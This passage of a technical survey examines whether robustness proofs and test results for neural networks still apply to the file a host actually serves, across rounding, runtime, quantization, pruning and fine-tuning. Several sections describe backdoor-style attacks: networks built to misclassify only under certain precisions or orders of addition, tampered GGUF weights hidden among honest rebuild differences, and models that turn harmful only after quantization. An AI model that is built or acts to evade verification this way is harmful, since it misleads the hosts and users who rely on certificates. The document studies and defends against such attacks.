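Szász and colleagues give the example of a machine that rounds downward and has to work out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³:

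- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the machine first rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³.
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1, which is the exact answer.

A single neuron may add up thousands of products, and it can add them in many different orders. A GPU splits a long sum among its processing units and then combines the partial sums. How it does this can depend on the hardware, the software library and the *batch size*, the number of inputs it processes together. A busy server may process the bank's cheque in the same batch as other customers' pictures, so other customers' traffic can affect how the machine adds up the bank's scores.

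The differences are usually tiny. They matter when two scores nearly tie, or when somebody has built a network to magnify them.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Most verifiers try to prove that every margin stays at or above zero for every input in a region D. Writing f(x) for the list of margins in exact arithmetic, the claim is:

∀x ∈ D, f(x) ≥ 0

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if this is true whenever it reports success. Szász and colleagues argue that users need a different claim. They write E for the deployment environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. If the order can vary, one input has several possible outputs, and r(x; E) is the set of all of them. The claim becomes:

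∀x ∈ D_E, ∀z ∈ r(x; E), z ≥ 0

Here D_E is the set of inputs in D that the machine's number format can represent. A verifier is *practically sound* if this second claim is true whenever the verifier reports success.

More careful arithmetic in the verifier does not show that the file computes the certified function. Checking a Farkas certificate in exact fractions proves only that the certified function has the verified property.

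Many verifiers guard against their own rounding errors with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range. After each addition, the verifier rounds the lower end of the range down and the upper end up, so the range always contains the exact sum. Szász and colleagues prove that the range also contains the machine's rounded sum if the machine adds in the same order as the verifier.

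A range that a verifier computes for one order of addition may not contain the result of another order. Suppose the verifier adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in that order. Every step is exact, so its range is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that rounds to the nearest number and starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 in turn and outputs 2⁵³, which is 2 below the verifier's lower bound. Szász and colleagues prove that such an example exists for any environment that permits every order and uses standard floating-point arithmetic with a fixed rounding mode.

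A verifier could avoid this by finding the order of addition that gives the lowest result and using that result as its lower bound, but no simple rule finds that order. For 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest first gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest result is NP-hard in general, which would mean that no known method stays fast as the sums get longer.

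### What the verifiers missed

To test whether this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues made versions of a digit classifier designed to behave normally in some environments and misclassify almost everything in others. Two versions responded to precision (32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic) and three to the order of addition. They ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software frameworks (PyTorch, and Flux for the Julia language), two kinds of processor (CPU and GPU), and batches of one or ten images.

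They then ran eight verifiers on the networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN is one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN. Each verifier checked 100 test images and caught a network only if it certified none of them.

| What the network responds to | Where it misclassified nearly everything | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| precision | at the precision its designers chose | all eight |
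| order, easy to catch | five of eight environments | none |
| order, harder to catch | one of eight environments | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| order, hardest to catch | none of the eight | all eight |

The clearest failures come from mismatched numerical precision. A 64-bit verifier can certify a network that classifies 98.11% of test images correctly at 64-bit precision but 0.11% at 32-bit. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier must be tailored to the precision the service uses.

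The evidence on the order of operations is a little weaker. Nobody has seen the hardest network misbehave, although Szász and colleagues reasonably argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, since listing every order a complex system might use is very difficult. The network that four verifiers missed did misbehave, but only in Flux on a GPU with one image at a time. The other four verifiers may have caught it by luck, because their methods don't guarantee coverage of every order.

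A host could expose these particular networks by trying a few dozen known images on the serving machine, but it would have to vary the batch size. In PyTorch on a GPU, the easiest network classified 0.11% of images correctly one at a time and 98.11% correctly in batches of ten. A careful attacker could alter far fewer answers, which a short test would probably miss.

Comparing digests does not help, because the file is the one the developer certified. The file does not specify the precision or the order of addition, so changing them does not change the digest. Binding by re-checking has the same limitation if the statement to be proved is about real numbers. An attestation that also names the container narrows the possibilities, but the same container can run on a different processor or with a different batch size.

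### A proof about a different graph

A proof can also cover the wrong function for reasons unrelated to rounding. Developers often write a network as a PyTorch program, export it to a format such as ONNX, and give the exported graph to a verifier. If the service runs the original program, it may compute a different function from the one the verifier checked.

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which the program a service runs can differ from the graph a verifier checks. Some exporters run the program once and record the operations it performs, so they leave out any branch the program did not take. Suppose the digit classifier's program inverts dark images before classifying them. If the developer exports it using a light image, the graph has no inversion step, and the verifier proves robustness for a network that classifies dark images without inverting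 them. The program and the graph can also differ in how they pad the edges of an image, or in which words of its input a language model may use.

TorchLean, their system, defines the network once in the proof language Lean. The program that runs the network and the program that checks certificates both use the same graph. Another verifier can do the hard search and supply a certificate C, and the intended guarantee is:

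checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⟹ Φ(⟦G⟧)

Here G is the graph, Φ is the property and ⟦G⟧ is the function that the graph computes.

This removes one source of error, but TorchLean does not prove anything about the GPU. It can call fast GPU routines written outside Lean. George and colleagues explicitly assume that those routines and the hardware's own 32-bit arithmetic match the Lean definitions. Developers can test both assumptions.

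A host that receives an ONNX file also depends on the file being converted correctly. In one benchmark, a Python script converted the ONNX files before Lean could read them, and the checks used the machine's ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The methods checked in Lean proved at most 6 of 30 properties, compared with 13 for α-CROWN without such a check. For now, TorchLean's main benefit is making these assumptions explicit, so a host can see what is in its trusted base.

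### Including the rounding error in the certificate

Murray addresses his own counterexamples with a certificate that accounts for rounding. No value of the bound *L* can account for it, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray therefore keeps *L* for the exact function and bounds the rounding error separately.

The argument goes from the tested image x to any other image x′ within distance ε:

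1. The machine's margin at x differs from the exact margin at x by at most E₁.
2. Between x and x′, the exact margin falls by at most L·ε.
3. The machine's margin at x′ differs from the exact margin there by at most E₂.

The host certifies the image if, for every rival digit:

machine's margin at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

In the earlier example, an image needed a margin above 1.2. If E₁ is 0.02 and E₂ is 0.03, it now needs a margin above 1.25.

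The certifier computes the error terms layer by layer. If D is the largest possible error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most α·D + β. Here α limits how much the layer can magnify an error, and β limits the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers being added. In the tampered classifier those numbers were huge, so the error terms were too, and Murray's new certifier certified no images at the standard radius. The certifier also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format.

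On ordinary networks at 32-bit precision, the certified rates were:

| Test set | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
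| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network at 64-bit precision before deployment. The difference between the two runs shows the rounding error for a given image. This error is often far below the worst case.

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images contain more pixel values and the permitted change is much smaller relative to the whole image, so the rounding error takes up more of the margin. The network's size does not explain the loss, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on another set of letters and digits.

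The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. ERAN, an older tool that also tries to account for rounding, did much worse in its 32-bit mode: on four of five image models, it could verify at most 0.02% of the test images. ERAN also includes DeepPoly and DeepZ, which both missed some of Szász and colleagues' networks, so developers still need to state which orders of addition a tool covers, even if it allows for rounding.

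Murray's error bound covers any order of addition, because it depends on how many numbers the machine adds and how large they are. In double precision, one addition has a relative error of at most 2⁻⁵³. For the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³, a bound of this kind allows an error of slightly more than 2 over the two additions, which covers the result that interval arithmetic missed. However, the machine-checked proof assumes addition from first to last. For other orders, Murray relies on a textbook result that he has not checked by computer.

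The certificate also assumes that the machine rounds each operation to the nearest number it can represent and keeps very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. TensorFlow replaces them with zero at 32-bit precision, so Murray ran the networks with his own simpler program. He extends the theory on paper to systems that replace small numbers this way. The theory does not yet cover operations that a library fuses into one step, special-purpose GPU routines or reduced-precision accelerators, so it does not apply to much of how companies serve models today.

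The method certified nothing at 16-bit precision, where each operation can have a relative error of 1/2,048. A neuron that takes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image as input could accumulate a worst-case error of about 150%. The certifier is also about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified, although Murray checked its exact-arithmetic core against a verified certifier's results.

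### Fixed-point arithmetic and a pinned runtime

A developer can avoid the problem of order by using *fixed-point arithmetic*, in which a program stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order makes no difference as long as the totals fit in the available bits. In 64-bit whole numbers, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1 in either order. The program still has to round when it multiplies, but at known points and by a limited amount. Szász and colleagues cite work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) that bounds this error for neural networks and, they say, allows practically sound verification.

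The drawback of fixed-point arithmetic is its narrow range. A signed 16-bit number in units of 1/256 can only represent values from −128 to just under 128, so the developer has to prove that no value falls outside that range. Converting an existing network to fixed point also produces a different network, so the certificate has to apply to the converted one.

The host could instead keep floating point and *pin* the runtime, which means fixing everything that affects the arithmetic. If the machine always adds in one known order, interval arithmetic in the same order and precision is practically sound. Szász and colleagues think practical soundness will need strong assumptions of this kind, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation.

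Pinning is harder than recording a version number because the host has to fix the processor, the libraries and the batch size, and for quantized files even compiler settings can matter. The verifier then has to follow every step of the computation. According to George and colleagues, NVIDIA's cuBLAS library may use different implementations of the same operation, and some parallel sums have no fixed order. With a fixed batch size, a service with few requests must either wait for more or fill the batch with dummy ones.

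The annual verification competition had to pin a runtime to decide which counterexamples were valid. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted region, and both answers could be counted as correct.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within the region. They ran the network on that input in one version of ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. If the output broke the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample counted as correct, and any tool that had reported the property as true lost points. If the output fell short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points, but no other tool lost any.

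Suppose a counterexample has to raise the score for 7 to at least the score for 1, and in the reference run it falls short by 0.00005. The tool that submitted it gets full points, and so can a tool that claimed no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues admit that this is a compromise and that the validity of a borderline counterexample depends on the implementation. Their reference was not completely fixed either, because it ran on whichever type of machine the tool's developers had chosen. This is strong evidence that the field has no general answer for borderline cases, so a certificate with very little margin should specify the runtime it applies to.

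### Certifying on the serving device

If the network has few possible inputs, the host can test every one on the machine that will run the network instead of modeling rounding mathematically. Mohsenvand (2026) does this in *Sketchpad* for a language model that performs arithmetic.

Sketchpad uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads images and text, with an adapter trained for the task. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. The model answers with a digit, any carry or borrow, and what to do next. The program writes these down and moves on. Since the model sees nothing else, its answer depends only on the current operation and the three cells. There are only 2,446 combinations of these, called *views*. Mohsenvand proves that if the model answers every view correctly, it gets every calculation right, however long the numbers are. The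 proof assumes the program lays out the steps correctly.

For each view, the margin is the correct token's score minus the highest score of any other token. If every score can move by up to τ, the correct token's score may fall by τ while another rises by τ, so the answer stays correct if the margin is greater than 2τ. Mohsenvand ran all 2,446 views at 16-bit precision in a web browser on an Apple M4 laptop. Every view passed, and the smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no carry. The model will therefore still answer correctly if every score changes by less than 1.51.

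That allowance is needed because the check runs one view at a time, whereas the service can process up to 32 together. When Mohsenvand placed every view in random batches, the largest change in any score was 1.09, which is within the limit. He tested only a sample of the possible batches, so an untested batch could in principle change a score more. But no margin shrank by more than 0.64, which suggests the risk is small.

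The check gives different results on the device than on a server. The smallest margin was 3.02 on the device, compared with 3.96 on a server at 32-bit precision. With an earlier adapter and the model compressed to 4 bits, some margins fell from +9.4 to −8.9, so the model gave wrong answers.

The certificate, a file that accompanies the model, lists the number format, the library version, the device, the margin of every view and a hash of every model file. The user's software rejects the certificate if any hash doesn't match the corresponding file it has loaded. By default, it then repeats the check for the 10% of views in each table with the lowest margins.

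The default check is sensible for detecting a slightly different GPU, but it is weak against a dishonest publisher. The software has to take the ranking from the certificate, so a publisher could list a failing view with a high margin and the software would not retest it. A new GPU can also behave differently on views outside the tenth that the software retests. A host that does not trust the publisher, or that uses different hardware, should run the full check, which took only three and a half minutes on the laptop.

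Sketchpad measures the actual scores instead of assuming the worst case at every step, so it can give a guarantee at 16-bit precision, where Murray's method certified nothing. But this works only when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. The digit classifier reads 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so the number of possible images has 1,889 digits. For the bank's cheques, a host would still need a bound that covers untested images.

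Restricting what the model sees is also essential. Chatbots normally read their earlier words before choosing the next one, so the number of possible inputs keeps growing. Mohsenvand proves that, for any finite set of tests, one can construct a model of this kind that passes them all but still makes a mistake in a longer calculation.

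## What remains of a guarantee after the file is changed

In the example at the start, the hosting company converts the digit classifier to a more compact number format before serving it. If the proofs and test results are bound to the original file's digest, none of them apply to the converted file, even if the conversion changed nothing that matters to the bank.

Hosts routinely make such changes. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) give as examples choosing a number format, compressing the model's working memory, and *pruning*, which sets some weights to zero. They point out that a guarantee tied to the description of one implementation no longer holds after any of these changes.

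A host can try to recover some assurance by repeating the change and comparing the results, limiting how far the change could move the model's outputs, reusing parts of the old proof, or verifying the new file from scratch.

### Repeating the change

*Re-derivation* means repeating a transformation such as quantization from its disclosed inputs and comparing the result with the published file byte for byte. If they match, the published file is what that transformation produces from those inputs, whoever made it.

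This matters a lot for *GGUF*, a file format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. A developer releases the full-precision weights, and someone else usually quantizes them, for example to 4 bits, and uploads the result. That person can sign the new file, but the signature doesn't show that the file came from the developer's weights.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, worked out what a stranger would need in order to repeat the quantization:

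- the full-precision weights
- the recipe, which gives the number format for each tensor
- the calibration file, which holds statistics on how much each weight matters, collected by running the model on sample text
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
- the build environment, meaning the version of the quantizing program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights file. None of the other 198 recorded everything on the list, and all omitted the build environment. That omission was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, the usual quantizing program, but none named the compiler or the processor type.

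At least three of the 198 files match if the person checking guesses the build environment, so the result of zero out of 198 does not mean that none of them can be reproduced.

The environment matters because of how the common GGUF formats store weights. They divide the weights into small blocks and store each block as a scale and a short whole-number code for each weight. Multiplying the scale by the code gives roughly the original weight. The quantizer looks for the scale with the smallest error, and when two scales nearly tie, rounding determines which one it picks.

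Compilers can affect rounding through *floating-point contraction*, which calculates a·b + c in one step and rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.7. It gets 0 if it rounds the product, 1.69, to 1.7 before subtracting, but −0.01 if it rounds only at the end.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories that disclose more than most. Using only the model cards, they matched one of the eight files. They then supplied two missing settings, the compiler's use of contraction and the exact recipe. The cards gave the recipe only as a standard label such as "Q4_K_M", but for three of the models the publisher had kept some tensors at a higher precision than the label implies.

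With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, and five matched on an arm64 processor. The test is so strict that two files failed on arm64 because of a single tensor each. Those tensors contained blocks of zeros, which the two types of processor store as different codes for the same values. The third file that failed on arm64 came from an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors its code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none reproduced that file.

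The comparison covered only the tensors' data, because the quantizer writes a local file path into the metadata. GGUF also stores the chat template in the metadata, so the host has to check the template separately.

Liu and Tsai regenerated a published calibration file from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself and state its digest, rather than only describe how to make it.

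Much of this is easy to fix for new files. When Liu and Tsai switched contraction off, the two platforms produced identical files in all four formats they tested, and the effect on quality was too small to distinguish from chance. Contraction is on by default where the processor supports it, and a proposal to change the default was still open in September 2026.

### Why a near match is not enough

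A host that accepts small differences because it cannot reproduce a file exactly may also accept tampering. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, an honest rebuild with a different compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Liu and Tsai tested whether simple statistics could distinguish such differences from tampering. An attacker could hide about two million small random edits among the honest differences if the host doesn't know which environment produced the file.

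A targeted attack needs far fewer edits. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers that represent a single token, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistics detected the change, but an exact comparison would.

Checking a random sample of blocks has a similar weakness. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the host would have to rebuild roughly 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Rebuilding the whole file is simpler, and not every user has to do it. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a public log.

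### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Re-derivation establishes where a file came from, but not whether the original model is malicious. A malicious original may even pass every test, because quantization can activate behaviour that the full-precision model doesn't show.

Suppose a neuron adds two weights, 0.6 and 0.7, and triggers a harmful response if the total exceeds 1.5. At full precision the total is 1.3, so nothing happens. A quantizer that rounds to whole numbers turns both weights into 1, so the total becomes 2 and the model gives the harmful response.

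An attacker can arrange this because many full-precision values round to the same quantized value. The attacker can start with a quantized model that misbehaves, then search the full-precision models that round to it for one that behaves well. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper by Egashira and colleagues that demonstrates such an attack on GGUF.

Such a model passes re-derivation because the publisher releases the prepared weights, quantizes them honestly and discloses every setting, so anyone who repeats the steps gets exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect this attack, which follows from the definition of re-derivation, but they did not measure it. A preliminary run of the published attack code on a small model produced no working attack, which is weak evidence either way.

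A test of the full-precision model therefore cannot replace a test of the quantized one. Re-derivation can still help connect a test to a file. If Eastfield tests the 4-bit version and the host's own quantization produces the same bytes, the digests match and Eastfield's result applies to the host's file.

### Limiting how far the outputs can move

If a change to the weights is small enough, it cannot alter a clear decision. Suppose the network gives its chosen digit a score of s₁ and the nearest rival a score of s₂, and the change moves every score by at most δ. In the worst case the winning score falls by δ while the rival's rises by δ:

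new margin ≥ (s₁ − δ) − (s₂ + δ) = (s₁ − s₂) − 2δ

The decision therefore stands if the old margin was above 2δ.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to verify a pruned network and carry the result back to the original. If the pruned network's margin stays above 2δ for every input within a given radius, the original is robust there too. The same argument can carry a result from the original to a modified network. For the digit classifier, proving an image robust required a margin above 1.2. If quantization moves each score by at most 0.25 for every image within the radius, the image needs a margin above 1.7 for the proof to cover the quantized network.

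The host still has to find δ. One way is to compute the size of the change to the weights, ε, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. If the scores can move by at most L for each unit of change, then δ is at most L·ε. This L limits the effect of changing the weights, so it differs from the constant in the robustness proof, which limits the effect of changing the image.

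Suppose the margin is 0.8 and L is 50:

- If ε is 0.005, no score moves by more than 0.25. The margin falls by at most 0.5, so the decision stands.
- If ε is 0.01, each score could move by 0.5. The margin could fall by 1.0, so the rule no longer guarantees the decision, although the network may well still make it.

The rule gives a guarantee for any ε below 0.008, a tight limit for a network of any size. A quantizer that stores weights in steps of 0.001 can change each one by up to 0.0005. With a million weights, ε could then be as large as 0.5, about 60 times the limit.

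Finding L is easiest when only the last layer changes, because each score is then a weighted sum of the same hidden values. If the vector of hidden values never has a length above 50, L is at most 50. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proves a slightly sharper limit for this case. In the example, it allows an ε of about 0.011 instead of 0.008, because a change that uses its full size to move one score cannot also move the other.

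Changes to earlier layers are harder to bound because every later layer can magnify them. An error in calculating such constants can also undo the guarantee. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes such an error in an earlier certifier, whose constants concerned changes to the input. After the researchers repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, the certifier calculated constants that were far too small and declared non-robust outputs robust.

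The host can avoid L by comparing the two networks directly. *Differential verification* bounds the difference between their outputs as an input passes through both. *Revisiting Differential Verification* applies it to pruned and retrained networks to try to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. The bounds can be much tighter than L·ε because they take into account which weights changed and what inputs those weights receive.

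### Checking agreement on particular inputs

A host may only need the edited model to keep its old decisions on a fixed list of inputs. It can then prune weights as long as the total possible reduction in the margin stays below the margin itself for every input on the list. Suppose the margin on one input is 0.8, and setting weights A, B and C to zero would lower it by at most 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. Pruning A and B would lower the margin by at most 0.5, so the decision on that input would not change. Pruning all three could lower it by as much as 0.9, so the old decision would no longer be guaranteed.

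Eamaz and Soltanalian use such budgets to certify large families of edits to GPT-2's output layer. The permitted edits set some weights to zero and reverse the sign of others. Every combination of permitted edits preserves all the model's predictions on the listed inputs, and nobody has to test each combination.

That guarantee doesn't extend to other text, so for new inputs Eamaz and Soltanalian rely on fresh random samples. If the old and new models agree on all *n* samples, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of inputs. For 1,000 samples, that limit is 0.3%.

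A limit on disagreement also limits how far an accuracy score can fall. If the original digit classifier is right on 98.4% of images and the new one disagrees with it on at most 0.3% of them, the new one must be right on at least 98.1%. The host can measure disagreement without knowing the correct digits, so it can use the bank's own unlabelled cheques.

The samples must resemble the inputs that the service will receive, and the host must finalize the new model before drawing them. This method gives little protection against a dishonest publisher, because 1,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

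### Proofs about fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a model may want to keep the new weights secret. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) propose a zero-knowledge proof that the new weights differ from those of a known base model only in a permitted way. Both sets of weights have public commitments.

The policy can cap the total size of the change (the ε of the margin rule), the number of weights that change, or the *rank* of the change, which is the smallest number of matrices, each a column multiplied by a row, that add up to it. Common adapters have a low rank by design.

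Shang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with an adapter of rank 8:

| Part of the model | Blocks | Limit on each block | Size of proof | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 48 | rank of at most 8 | 106 KB | 1.4 minutes |
| feedforward layers | 24 | total size of at most 3.0 | 1.6 MB | 4.6 minutes |
| token embedding | 1 | at most 200 changed weights | 30 KB | 12.4 seconds |
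| whole model | 73 | | 1.7 MB | 6.2 minutes |

Checking the whole proof took 10.5 milliseconds. Sending the full list of changes would have required 216 megabytes and revealed the changes. The system is a Python prototype that simulates some of the cryptography, so this time is only a rough guide to how long a finished version would take.

The evidence is weakest for the cap on an update's total size. To check it, the system multiplies each weight's change by +1 or −1 at random, adds up the results, and repeats this 40 times. A large change should produce at least one large sum. Shang and colleagues report that the check caught 498 of 500 updates that were one and a half times the permitted size. By the formula they give for the cutoff, though, the check should catch only about one in eight. The outline of their security proof also seems to use an inequality in the wrong direction. Other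 researchers should check this part before anyone relies on it.

Shang and colleagues say that their method constrains how the parameters change, not how the model behaves. They note that capping the total size of the parameter change at ε limits the change in the outputs to L·ε, but that this limit can be very conservative. With an L of 50, a cap of 3.0 on one block would let each score move by up to 150.

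The other two limits don't provide an ε, because a change can have a rank of 1, or affect a single weight, and still be as large as the attacker likes. The GPT-2 policy doesn't cap the size of changes to 49 of the 73 blocks, so the margin rule can't guarantee anything about the finished model.

These proofs could still help a regulator who has approved a small adapter and wants to know that the company changed nothing else. They would not show that the adapter is harmless.

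### Reusing parts of an old proof

The toy network's certificate still held after one of three changes to a single weight. It failed after another, even though the changed network was still safe. When an old certificate fails in this way, the producer may still be able to reuse most of it.

A certificate for a small network is often a tree of cases, with a short proof at each leaf. New weights can break some of these proofs, but every neuron is still either on or off, so the cases still cover every possibility. A verifier can therefore keep the tree and prove only the leaves again, which is called *incremental verification*.

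Ugare and colleagues illustrate the reuse of an earlier proof with a network that has four ReLUs. Proving the property from scratch takes four splits and nine calls to the routine that calculates bounds. For a second network with slightly different weights, starting again would also take nine calls, but starting from the five leaves of the first proof's tree of splits takes only five. Their tool, IVAN, also removes splits that helped little in the first proof. In this example, three leaves remain, so three calls are enough.

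If IVAN can't prove a leaf for the new network, it splits that case further, so it can still prove the property if it is true or find a counterexample if it is false. Either may take longer than the user is willing to wait.

The time saved depends on how much the weights have changed. Ugare and colleagues tested image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 neurons. IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as starting again after quantization to 16 bits, but only 1.3 to 2 times as fast after quantization to 8 bits, which changes the weights more. In the best single case, it cut a proof from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the overall speed-ups were 9.5 times at 16 bits and 3.1 times at 8 bits.

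Other tools reuse different parts of the earlier verification. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, transfer bounds on the network's intermediate values and report speed-ups of up to 4.1 times on quantized and pruned networks. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends Marabou to check the old proofs against the new weights, which was faster in most cases when the change was not large.

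More recent gains have been modest for a host that wants a proof. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that directs its search towards the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Olive clearly beats earlier methods when the new network violates the property, but only matches IVAN when the property holds. It would be most useful for rejecting a bad conversion quickly.

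Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined a related method that saves bounds from one proof and reuses them for other questions. Their tool skips the reuse when it is unlikely to help, and on average it was 1.13 times as fast as an existing reuse technique. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also reuses results across questions about an unchanged network, which could help a host that has converted a network once and must now verify it around many different images.

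All of this requires the old and new networks to have the same structure. Quantizing the weights, fine-tuning them or setting some to zero usually keeps the structure the same, but deleting whole neurons does not. The method also works only on networks that verifiers can handle, which rules out large language models.

Even with incremental verification, a host should ask for a new proof that it can check against the new file. If publishers shipped the old tree with the model, a host that quantizes the model itself could use the tree as a starting point for that proof.

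### Verifying again from scratch

Checking the changed file from scratch is the only option that doesn't depend on how it relates to the original. It works even if the host doesn't know how somebody changed the model, as long as a verifier can handle the new network or the host has the right tests.

For the digit classifier, this may well be the best choice. The host can calculate a new constant for the robustness proof from the converted network and add an allowance for rounding at run time. Repeating Eastfield's accuracy test on 10,000 small images also takes little compute.

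Properties that need a long search take more computation to verify. In Ugare and colleagues' tests, some proofs for networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons did not finish within 100 seconds when the verifier started from scratch. For a large language model, verifying again means repeating the safety and accuracy tests, which provide evidence about the new file but no proof.

A publisher can spare every host this work by quantizing the model first and verifying the quantized version. Most hosts want one of a few common formats, so the publisher could release a version in each, with its own certificate and test results. Each certificate would then cover the file a host loads, and the full-precision model would need a guarantee only if someone planned to run it.

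The right choice depends on how the file has changed and which claim the host wants to keep:

| Change | What survives | Cheapest sound check |
|---|---|---|
| format conversion | claims about the network, if its weights and calculations are the same | repeat the conversion and compare the bytes, or compare every tensor and the graph |
| quantization | proof of origin, if re-derivation succeeds; decisions with a margin above 2δ | re-check the certificate on the new weights; for a language model, repeat the tests on the quantized file |
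| pruning | decisions with a margin above 2δ; the old tree of cases, if no neurons are missing | re-check the certificate and prove again only the leaves that fail |
| fine-tuning | usually no claim about behaviour | for a small network, start from the old tree; for a language model, repeat the tests |
| merged adapter | claims about the base model and the adapter as separate files | repeat the merge and compare the bytes, then test the merged model |
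| edited template | proofs that depend only on the weights | confirm that the weights' digests are unchanged, then repeat every test that used the template |
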